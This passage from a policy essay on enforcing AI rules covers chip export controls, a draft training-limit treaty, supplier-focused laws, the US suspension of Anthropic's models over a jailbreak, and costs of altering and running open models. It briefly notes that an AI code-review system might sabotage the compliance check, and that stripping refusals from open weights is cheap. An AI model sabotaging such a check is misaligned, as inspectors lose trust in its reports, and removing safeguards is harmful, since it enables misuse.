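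The controls seem to have held China back. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, even with the smuggled chips. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, told Expansión that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing capacity as China in 2026. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that China's own chips were often defective and that many developers shared the supply, which made large-scale training much harder, though not impossible. This could change, as Huawei, China's leading chip designer, said in September 2026 that its next AI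 chip would be ready three quarters earlier than planned.

### The accusations against Moonshot

In July 2026 the US government accused a Chinese start-up, Moonshot AI, of getting round the controls to build its Kimi K3 model. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 processors and had used similar hardware in Thailand. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it copies much of the other's ability, to copy Anthropic's Fable model. Some experts doubted that Fable could be the main source of K3's abilities, because the two models came out so close together. Anthropic had earlier accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts to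 hold more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models.

More evidence about the chips appeared in November, when The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts* relayed a Bloomberg report on documents filed with regulators in Beijing. According to the documents, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, and each server was valued at roughly 350 per cent above the American price. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s China Spy Fallout Deepens* reports that the filings placed the servers in China. Moonshot disputed the documents' accuracy, and they no longer mentioned the company after Bloomberg asked about them. It is unclear whether anyone had a licence.

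Like Moonshot, the Chinese developer DeepSeek is under suspicion. In February, a US official said it had trained its latest model on banned Nvidia chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026).

If the accusations are true, the controls failed to keep the best chips from well-funded companies, but they made those chips several times more expensive. At the usual eight chips per server, Moonshot's 32 servers would hold 256 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run requires.

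Distillation is the harder problem for this approach. A company can question a stronger model over the internet and benefit from the compute used to train it without owning as many chips. In *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, the technology editor of the news site Semafor argues that a country can't stop software at its border and should strengthen its own defences. To prevent distillation, a government would have to control who can use the strongest models as well as who can buy chips.

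### A treaty to limit training

Unlike export controls, which limit who gets chips, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would limit what anyone may do with them. It is meant to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the treaty, press other countries to join, and deny AI chips to those that refused.

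| Activity | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an older model, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs an advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, and approved methods |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a declared and monitored facility |
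| Smaller set of chips | May stay where it is |

These limits are very strict. The ban begins at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's frontier law. DeepSeek-V3, a strong open-weight model, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train and would have been illegal. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Models whose weights are already public can't be recalled, so the treaty would let people keep using them and forbid only large changes to them.

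The chip limit reinforces the training limits. Sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, perform about 1.6×10^16 operations per second. At that rate, an undeclared cluster just under the limit would take 7.3 days to reach the monitored range at 10^22 FLOP, and two years to reach the forbidden range at 10^24 FLOP. The rule would affect few hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

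Under the draft treaty, a country that suspected another of hiding a project could ask for a challenge inspection. If every member of the treaty's Executive Council consented, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China, so each of the two countries most able to build superintelligence could block an inspection on its own soil. A refusal would look suspicious, and each country would still have its own spies and satellites.

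Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is currently no political will for such an agreement. In 2025, they thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, and that delay would weaken it.

### Why research comes under control too

Delay matters mainly because training keeps getting more efficient, which is also the reason Narayanan and Kapoor gave against licences. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 16 H100s for two years would, three years later, need less than one H100 for the same time. Eventually the treaty would have to regulate home computers. Sudden advances are worse because they give little warning. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute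 needed by a factor of seven on its own.

Scher (2026) concludes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt has to cover compute, algorithms and data, so that progress in one doesn't cancel limits on another. The draft agreement would therefore restrict research on better general-purpose training methods, on training spread across many sites, and on faster AI chips. It would allow research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, as long as the work didn't advance general abilities.

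Restricting research gives up much of the advantage of regulating chips, because the rules would apply to anyone with a good idea and a computer, while a rule about large clusters could ignore private programmers. Scher's answer is partly that probably only tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research, which is few enough to monitor. And although many ideas can be tested on a small cluster, researchers often need a much larger one to find out whether those ideas still work at scale.

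Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a covert project with skilled security staff and secret data centres. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek might break the rules, though such companies generally obey the law and the authorities know where to find them. Academics or other researchers with few resources might continue their work out of conviction, but Scher expects them to progress slowly, if at all, unless they discover a new way of building AI.

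Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance. Eight would help uncover covert projects, twelve would monitor declared organisations, five would check how declared chips are used, and three would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. They include interviews, sting operations and lie detectors, though scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable. Some, such as educating researchers about the rules, would support verification but not detect violations directly.

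Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the tools against covert projects. The model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Whistleblowing should work best against projects with many staff, since each person is a possible informant.

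Intelligence agencies could watch known experts and organisations for chip rentals or unusual hiring, and search for unsuspected projects. Scher warns that AI research is harder to find than past weapons programmes, because its only conspicuous physical inputs are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few of them. But some researchers who defy the controls might reveal themselves by publishing their results.

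For declared companies, Scher favours automated code review. An AI system would read a company's code and experiment logs and report only whether it had found forbidden research, so that human inspectors never saw trade secrets. The inspectors would need to know that the company had submitted everything. They would also have to trust the AI system, since the company might trick it or it might sabotage the check itself.

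The review of training runs is meant to catch a cheat who develops a new method on a small secret cluster and then wants to use it on a large monitored one. Inspectors read the training code before the run and look for unapproved methods. An unfamiliar method suggests that somebody has done forbidden research. This seems to me the cleverest idea on the list, because the cheat has to reveal the secret method to benefit from it, but it fails if the cheat also has a large secret cluster.

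If frontier AI research were a crime, most researchers might stop. Scher informally estimates that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, because people fear prison, dislike stigma and need investors, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold gain in efficiency that now takes one year would take between 10 and 100 years. The estimate depends on people believing that the authorities will enforce the law. The researchers who carried on would also be the most determined, and AI systems could replace some of those who left.

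### Secret data centres

Scher names secret data centres as the hardest problem. A covert project could use one to test ideas and to run AI systems that generate the ideas and write the code. The authorities can look for people as well as chips while research still depends on human experts, but a covert project will need only the chips once AI systems can do the research. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of the research by the time any treaty takes effect.

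By the draft agreement's figures, 16 H100s need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so 1,000 would need about 12 days. Scher and colleagues become unsure that anyone would find a data centre once it is as small as 1,000 chips. The limit includes a safety margin, and the same 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP. But Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have already moved enough computing capacity into China to fill more than 600 data centres of that size. The smugglers had no global register to evade, so a treaty might track new chips better. It would still have to find the old ones through sales records, power consumption and interviews with the technicians who build data centres.

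### Keeping chips and weights from rogue actors

The AI safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google head Schmidt and Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, have the narrower aim of keeping advanced chips and dangerous model weights away from terrorists and small pariah states. They rely on the threat of sabotage, the plan that Arnold criticises, to manage rivalry between the great powers, so their chip controls don't have to stop China from building powerful AI. They even hope China would help, since it has no more interest than the United States in arming terrorists.

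Hendrycks and colleagues propose more inspectors, tamper-evident cameras in data centres, and chips that calculate their location from signal delays and shut down in the wrong country. These measures are meant to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers deliver, though they don't expect to stop every one. Nvidia has built software that can show which country a chip is in, but it offers the software only as an option and has opposed a law requiring it. One such bill, the Chip Security Act, was still before Congress in late November 2026.

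Hendrycks and colleagues take a similar approach to model weights. They think companies should protect weights well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, but not a superpower's best spies. Security against those spies could take years to achieve and would drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of research staff at most US AI companies. They also think theft by a rival state may be far less dangerous than publication, which gives everyone permanent access to the model. They want an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

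The smuggling record is less damaging to this plan than to the treaty, because the largest known schemes supplied companies in China and the record shows no sign of terrorists assembling huge clusters. But the same market also sells small lots. Epoch AI cites newspaper reports of more than 70 dealers in China, many of them handling dozens of chips a month, and selling the chips there is legal. A rich terrorist group could probably buy a few dozen. It would have much more trouble buying, housing and powering tens of thousands unnoticed. The protection the plan offers therefore depends on what a group could do with a few dozen chips and a model someone else had trained.

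## The case for enforcing against companies, hosts and users

Most people who use AI rely on a model that a company runs on its own or rented servers, and never write or train one themselves. Under the third position, the law would therefore bind companies and users and mostly leave private programmers alone.

### How safety law treats home-made software

Aviation law already works roughly this way. A company that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which also covers the aircraft's software. Under the usual standard, DO-178C, engineers grade each program by the worst harm its failure could cause. If failure could bring down the aircraft, the program is Level A, and its makers have to test every condition that affects a decision in the code. Level E programs have no effect on safety and need no such testing. Anyone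 may write flight software at home, because it endangers nobody until somebody installs it in an aircraft, and the regulator controls that step. Amateurs may fit uncertified electronics in aircraft that they have mostly built themselves, but may not carry paying passengers.

Medical-device law also concentrates on makers and sellers. A US company generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it markets software that decides how much of a drug to give. But some people with type 1 diabetes write such software for themselves. Their bodies make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they have to inject it or wear a pump. Too much insulin can kill within hours. In 2013 Dana Lewis and Scott Leibrand connected a glucose sensor and an insulin pump to a small computer. Every few minutes, the computer read the sensor, predicted the user's blood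 sugar and automatically adjusted the pump's insulin delivery. The FDA did not approve the first commercial system of this kind until 2016.

Lewis and Leibrand published their design, and other programmers wrote phone apps that do the same job. The developers of one such app, Loop, publish code and instructions, and each user builds the app themselves. A rule about selling devices is hard to apply here because nobody sells the finished device. In 2019, after one user received an insulin overdose and needed medical treatment, the FDA warned patients and doctors about unauthorised systems, but it could do little more without searching people's phones.

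The home-made software seems to work well. *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside et al., 2022) reports a randomised trial of an open-source system with 97 children and adults in New Zealand. After six months, users of the system spent 14 percentage points more of the day with safe blood sugar than people who adjusted their own pumps, and nobody in either group had a severe low. Tidepool, a non-profit, needed FDA clearance to offer a version of Loop to the general public, and received it in 2023. The law thus applied once an organisation wanted to distribute a finished product widely, but not to individuals.

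The analogy is limited because somebody who runs a dangerous AI model at home may be risking the lives of strangers. People who use their own software to dose themselves mostly risk their own lives, which makes it easy for a regulator to tolerate them.

### Scherer's certificates

The lawyer Matthew Scherer worked out an early version of this approach for AI. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, named four features of AI research that make it hard to regulate in advance:

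- It is discreet, because developers need little visible infrastructure.
- It is diffuse, because people in different countries can work on one component.
- It is discrete, because people can design the components separately, years apart and with no plan to combine them.
- It is opaque, because outsiders may be unable to tell how the finished system works.

Scherer used scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code, as an example of diffuse work. On a single day in April 2015, nine people made 19 changes to it. The six who gave their locations were in four countries. Some contributors to such projects use false names, and none can know who will later use the code or what they will build with it. After an accident, there might be dozens of possible defendants, most of whom never foresaw the product that caused the harm.

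Scherer thought McGinnis had overstated the resources that AI work needs. Colleges had seemed the natural place for it in 2009, but by 2016 a person with a smartphone could contribute. Scherer still saw some hope for regulation, because the most significant advances would probably come from organisations that regulators could easily find. Google had paid $500 million for the AI company DeepMind, other large firms were investing heavily, and big companies had more money, staff and computing power than any hobbyist. This forecast has held up well for frontier models.

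Scherer proposed a government agency that would certify AI systems as safe but couldn't ban uncertified ones. A developer who wanted a certificate would test the system in a closed environment, hand over the source code and test results, and let the agency run its own tests. Certification would be voluntary, but developers would have an incentive to seek it because it would reduce their legal liability. Someone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. If the system was uncertified and in commercial sale or use, the victim would need to prove only that it caused the harm, and could collect full damages from any company that had developed, distributed, sold or operated it.

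Suppose an uncertified system does $10 million of damage. A hobbyist with $20,000 in savings wrote the faulty part, and a company worth $50 million built it into a product. Under Scherer's scheme, the victim could collect the full $10 million from the company, which could then try to recover some of it from the hobbyist but would probably get very little. The company therefore has a strong reason to check the hobbyist's code beforehand or buy a certified product instead. The rule thus affects how private programmers' code can be used without anyone monitoring them as they write it.

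The scheme gives no protection against a programmer who sells nothing and doesn't mind causing harm. Its deterrent effect also weakens as the possible damage grows. A company worth $50 million can lose no more than that, whether its product does $50 million of damage or $50 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no added reason to prevent the larger loss. Scherer proposed a fund to compensate victims of certified systems when the companies responsible couldn't pay, but the fund would pay only after the harm had happened. When the possible damage exceeds what a company can pay, Polinsky and Shavell recommend penalties for the dangerous act itself.

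### Whom the laws bind now

The main laws on AI and software safety put most of their duties on suppliers, and several add a size threshold.

| Law | Who has duties | Who has few or none | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Suppliers of such models, with heavier duties above 10^25 FLOP | Private users; suppliers of free open-source models below 10^25 FLOP | Duties began in August 2025, fines became possible in August 2026 |
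| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of commercial software and connected devices | Authors of non-commercial open-source software | Reporting duties began in September 2026, most others begin in December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | All smaller developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Smaller developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |
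| Federal FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, in three tiers | All smaller developers | Pending in the House of Representatives |

The EU AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk". Its supplier must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

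A supplier who publishes a model's weights under a free licence can skip the technical documentation, but still has to publish a summary of the training content and respect copyright. This exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so the European legislature didn't treat openness as a reason to exempt the most capable models.

The Act leaves out most people who alter a model after its release. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its legal supplier only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Making an "abliterated" model takes a tiny fraction of that, so the people who do it will rarely have a supplier's duties under the Act, though they may be breaking other laws.

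Some of the Act's rules apply to use instead. Employers, for example, may not use AI to read their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Such a rule is easier to enforce than a rule on writing code, because the people affected are present and can complain. The duties on users don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers ordinary software as well as AI. It will require manufacturers to design products securely and to fix flaws for years after the sale. They must already warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. A volunteer who gives code away and earns nothing from it has none of these duties. A company that builds the volunteer's code into a product is responsible for the whole product, much as in Scherer's scheme. Foundations that look after open-source projects have light duties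 and face no fines.

The American state laws are narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), California requires large developers to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's law imposes similar duties and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. A hobbyist could not realistically reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold, because the 16 H100s that the draft treaty would let people keep undeclared would need about 200 years to do so.

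### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said it concerned only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes three tiers of AI developers. Any developer above 10^26 FLOP must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about critical safety incidents, such as theft of the weights or loss of control over the model. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, must also publish and follow a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit. A "very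 large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending, must also hire a licensed verification organisation, which can see unredacted records at any time and judges whether the safety measures are good enough.

A company must meet both of a tier's conditions to be placed in it, so a start-up that had spent $3 billion on a powerful model but earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest tier, with no safety plan or audit required. The bill would let officials raise the thresholds but has no provision for lowering them. As a backstop, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on any frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the company used the model only internally. Defying such an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

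The verification organisations are meant to fix a weakness of the state laws. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who helped develop the idea, argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that transparency laws leave companies "grading their own homework", and compares independent verification to a crash test. She also says nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe. Regulators can easily find a company with billions of dollars in revenue, but it is much harder to establish whether its model meets a safety standard when the science behind that standard is unfinished.

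The bill is still some way from becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. On November 19 Trahan outlined a revision that would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but the full text was still unpublished ten days later. The country still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December, Keith (2026) noted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

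### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the US government showed how much it could do even without such a law. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before it could let any foreign national, abroad or in the United States, use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it couldn't check customers' nationality in real time.

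In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards, that amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws it saw in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and open legal process. It argued that no company could release a new frontier model if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall.

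The legal basis was also doubtful, and a customer sued on June 23. American export law lets officials tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence to export a particular item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether Anthropic was exporting anything. The law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but a Fable user only sends a question and gets an answer, without seeing the weights or the code. The government had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Its best reply is probably that access makes distillation possible. The essay argues that this is unconvincing, because the rules on such domestic exports exempt finished programs, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from them.

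The dispute was short. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on June 26 the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and both models returned the next day. Fortune (2026) quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

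This is strong evidence that a government can control a hosted model. With one letter to one company, the government removed a product that, by Anthropic's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people. This took only hours and happened before any court had ruled on whether the order was lawful. Officials didn't need to inspect any user's computer. But the control was crude, because the order was about foreigners and Americans lost the models too. If the company had already had a system for checking identities, it might have been able to cut off only the people named in the order.

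The same letter would have achieved much less if Anthropic had published the weights. Dawn reported that the restrictions increased interest in open models, many of them Chinese, which no government can switch off once people have downloaded them. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 per cent in January to 33 per cent in June. Most of that period came before the order, so price probably explains more of the fall. Still, a government that restricts only closed models gives their users a reason to move to models it controls less.

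### Open models left out of testing

The White House has made the gap between closed and open models official, at least for testing. In June President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme in which companies let the government examine their most advanced models before release. On August 4 officials told American AI companies at a private meeting that the programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

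Other reports suggest that the exemption was broader. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, described it as covering open models in general. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, drew on American coverage in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) and reported that the exemption included American open models. By that account, the programme applied only to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though open models might be reviewed later if they became much more capable. The White House didn't intend to publish the details.

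Chinese models are exempt partly because the White House lacks the jurisdiction to make a company in Beijing submit to tests. That reason doesn't apply to an American developer of an open model, which officials can find as easily as they found Anthropic. Testing before release is also more valuable for an open model, because the developer can't withdraw it afterwards. Politics and economics better explain why American open models are exempt. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a conference that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and that formal regulation would be "obsolete" within 48 hours. The technology industry had also publicly objected to curbs on open models.

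### Banning companies from hosting a model

A large open model still needs hardware to run on, usually in a company's data centre. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies the use of AI, has argued that a ban on corporate hosting would work even if people kept downloading the weights. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published if they apply at the right chokepoints.

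The argument starts from the size of the best models. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, so just holding it in memory requires seven H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Hardly anyone has those at home, so most people who want to use such a model do so through a hosting company. The company advertises which models it offers, so violations are easy to see, and it has offices, bank accounts and other business to lose. Large customers would probably avoid a forbidden model too, since their lawyers and insurers would object. Total use would fall steeply even if the files remained easy to download.

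Critics object that such bans burden law-abiding users without stopping malicious ones. A hospital that runs an open model on rented servers to keep patients' records private would obey the ban and lose the model, as would a security team that uses it to find flaws before criminals do. The June order had this effect on defenders. Axios reported that the loss of Anthropic's models had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. A criminal group with a private copy, however, needs only enough hardware for a few users, and could rent it under a false name without telling the supplier which model it meant to run.

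The objection is right about capable and patient attackers, but many people who misuse AI use whatever is convenient, as the accounts that Anthropic banned for misusing Claude suggest. A ban would force them to find hardware, set up the model and avoid mistakes that might identify them, and some would give up. Identity checks on people who rent large amounts of computing power would make evasion harder still, but would also reduce everyone's privacy somewhat. The case for a ban is therefore strongest for a model that is too large to run at home and has few legitimate uses that a safer model couldn't serve.

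Foreign hosts are harder to enforce against. If only the United States banned a model, an American could send requests to a server in another country, and the government would have to block the connection or press that country to act. Mollick told Dawn that if models as capable as Mythos are considered risky, "China will also not want them to be open". If so, the two countries with the most AI companies might both restrict hosting, leaving far fewer places to run a banned model. But Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, amid a wave of Chinese open models that rival the best American ones, so Beijing had not changed its policy in time to stop these releases.

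## How cheaply dangerous AI can be built in private

Training Kimi K3 required a company with many chips, but anyone can now download it for free. Moonshot put the weights online on July 27, 2026, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Users may alter the weights and run them on their own machines. Whether AI has the low entry barriers of ordinary software therefore depends on whether someone wants to train a model or use one that has already been released.

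The table gives rough costs for four activities. The costs are based on an H100 that rents for $2.50 an hour and performs 10^15 operations per second, about half its peak speed. At that rate, one dollar buys about 1.4×10^18 FLOP.

| Activity | Example | Hardware | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | A run of 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 H100s for four months | $70 million to $190 million |
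| Training a small model | The smallest version of GPT-2 | 8 H100s for two minutes | Less than $1 |
| Altering a published model | Improving the reasoning of a model with 32 billion weights | 16 H100s for 26 minutes | About $17 |
| Running a published model | Kimi K3 | 24 H100s | About $60 an hour |

### Training from scratch

Companies seldom reveal the size of their training runs. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP, and many far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 28 million chip-hours and cost about $70 million.

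Real runs are less efficient than that. At the same rates, DeepSeek-V3 would have cost about $2 million to train, but DeepSeek put the rental cost at $5.6 million. If a frontier developer's run were equally inefficient, it would cost nearly $190 million. Neither figure includes staff, data or failed experiments. Many companies but very few individuals could afford this.

Small models, by contrast, have become very cheap to train. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to match the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in as little training time as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The record has fallen from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, after 82 improvements, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The cost of renting the GPUs for a record run has fallen from $15 to less than 70 cents.

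GPT-2 is too weak to be dangerous. A cheap model is more likely to matter if it covers a narrow subject, as CodonBERT, Ball's $1,000 mRNA model, does. If any models of this kind are dangerous, a rule aimed at them would face the full enforcement problem, because training one costs no more than a good laptop.

### Altering a published model

Anyone who starts from published weights gets the expensive initial training for free. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) took a model with 32 billion published weights and trained it further on 1,000 hard problems with worked solutions. The further training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and raised the model's score on a difficult American mathematics contest from 27 to 50 per cent.

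Altering a model as large as Kimi K3 costs more, but still very little compared with training it from scratch. Training takes roughly six operations per token (a word or part of a word) for each active parameter, and K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters on any one token. Further training on 10 million tokens, the length of about 80 novels, would therefore take 6×10^18 FLOP, or about $4 of computing. In practice the whole model has to be in memory, so the user would have to rent at least 24 chips for a few hours, which would cost a few hundred dollars. Training on ten billion tokens, enough to cover a new subject in depth, would cost about $4,300 in theory and probably several times that in practice.

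Removing a model's refusals is usually a small job by this standard. Adding an ability the model lacks is harder, because it takes good training data as well as chips. Training on the 1,000 problems cost little, but the researchers selected them from 59,000. A group that wanted to teach a model how to make a weapon would need reliable material on the subject, and companies and governments can keep some of that secret.

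### Running a published model

A computer normally keeps all of a model's weights in fast memory while the model runs. According to *Kimi K3*, the page Moonshot AI published with the model's files, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored at four bits (half a byte) each. At that size the weights fill 1.4 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 18 chips.

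The actual requirement is slightly higher, at roughly 1.56 terabytes, or 20 H100s, according to Thunder Compute, which rents out chips. This is partly because the format stores an extra scaling factor for every 32 weights. Servers usually hold eight chips, so the smallest practical setup is three servers, or 24 chips, which also leaves room for the text the model is working on. These cost about $60 an hour to rent, or around $750,000 to buy at 2025 prices. Northflank, another cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, but that is for businesses with many users.

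A patient user could manage with much less. K3 divides most of its weights into 896 groups called experts and uses only 16 of them for each token, so the computer reads about 52 gigabytes of weights per token. A fast solid-state drive could supply perhaps 10 gigabytes per second, enough to produce a token every five seconds. A thousand-word answer would take about two hours. K3 also reasons at length before it answers, and a hard question that needed 50,000 tokens would take three days. A server with two terabytes of ordinary memory might answer the same question in an hour and a half.

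Someone planning an attack might accept a three-day wait that no business would. This weakens the case for banning companies from hosting a model, though a ban would still stop anyone who needed thousands of answers a day.

A patient user gets a model close to the best available. K3 finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many tests, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. K3 scored 93.5 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 92.6 for Fable 5, but on Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and harder test, it scored 43.5 per cent, compared with 53.3 for Fable 5.

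A good gaming card has 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model of about 30 billion parameters at half a byte per parameter. Such models are now better than the data-centre models of a few years ago. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that gpt-oss-20b, which fits on such a card, does substantially better on a broad academic test than GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model released in 2020, though both took the same amount of compute to train. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models running on one gaming card matched the benchmark scores of the best models from six to twelve months earlier. Benchmarks probably overstate the abilities of small models, which store fewer facts and tend to lose track of long tasks.

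### How fast training gets cheaper

If nobody published a model with some dangerous ability, a private group would have to train its own, and would have to wait until it could afford to. Suppose that reaching the ability costs C at first and that the cost falls by a factor of f each year. After t years it is C/f^t. A group with a budget of B can pay once that equals B, which happens after

t = ln(C / B) / ln(f) years.

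To fall from $100 million to $10,000, the cost must drop by a factor of 10,000. This takes 8.4 years if costs fall threefold each year and four years if they fall tenfold. A group with ten times the money would wait about two years less in the slower case and one year less in the faster case.

The factor of three comes from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists similar estimates, including a guess of four by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Newer estimates are mostly higher. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave a best guess of ten, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between two and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025.

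One reason for the gap is that the older figure covers only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. The newer figures are also meant to include post-training, the later stage in which developers teach the model to reason and follow instructions. Another reason is poor data. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and some tune their models to do well on the benchmarks researchers use to compare them. One commenter on the catch-up post thought its figures were reasonable for the cost of reaching a benchmark score but too high as a measure of algorithmic progress.

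These factors describe how much less computing a given ability needs. The price of computing also falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to a figure cited in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Multiplying the two gives the total fall in cost.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Yearly fall in cost | Years from $100 million to $10,000 |
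|---|---|---|---|
| Models from 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 13 | 3.6 |
| Epoch AI's 80 per cent range | 2 to 50 | 2.6 to 65 | 9.6 to 2.2 |
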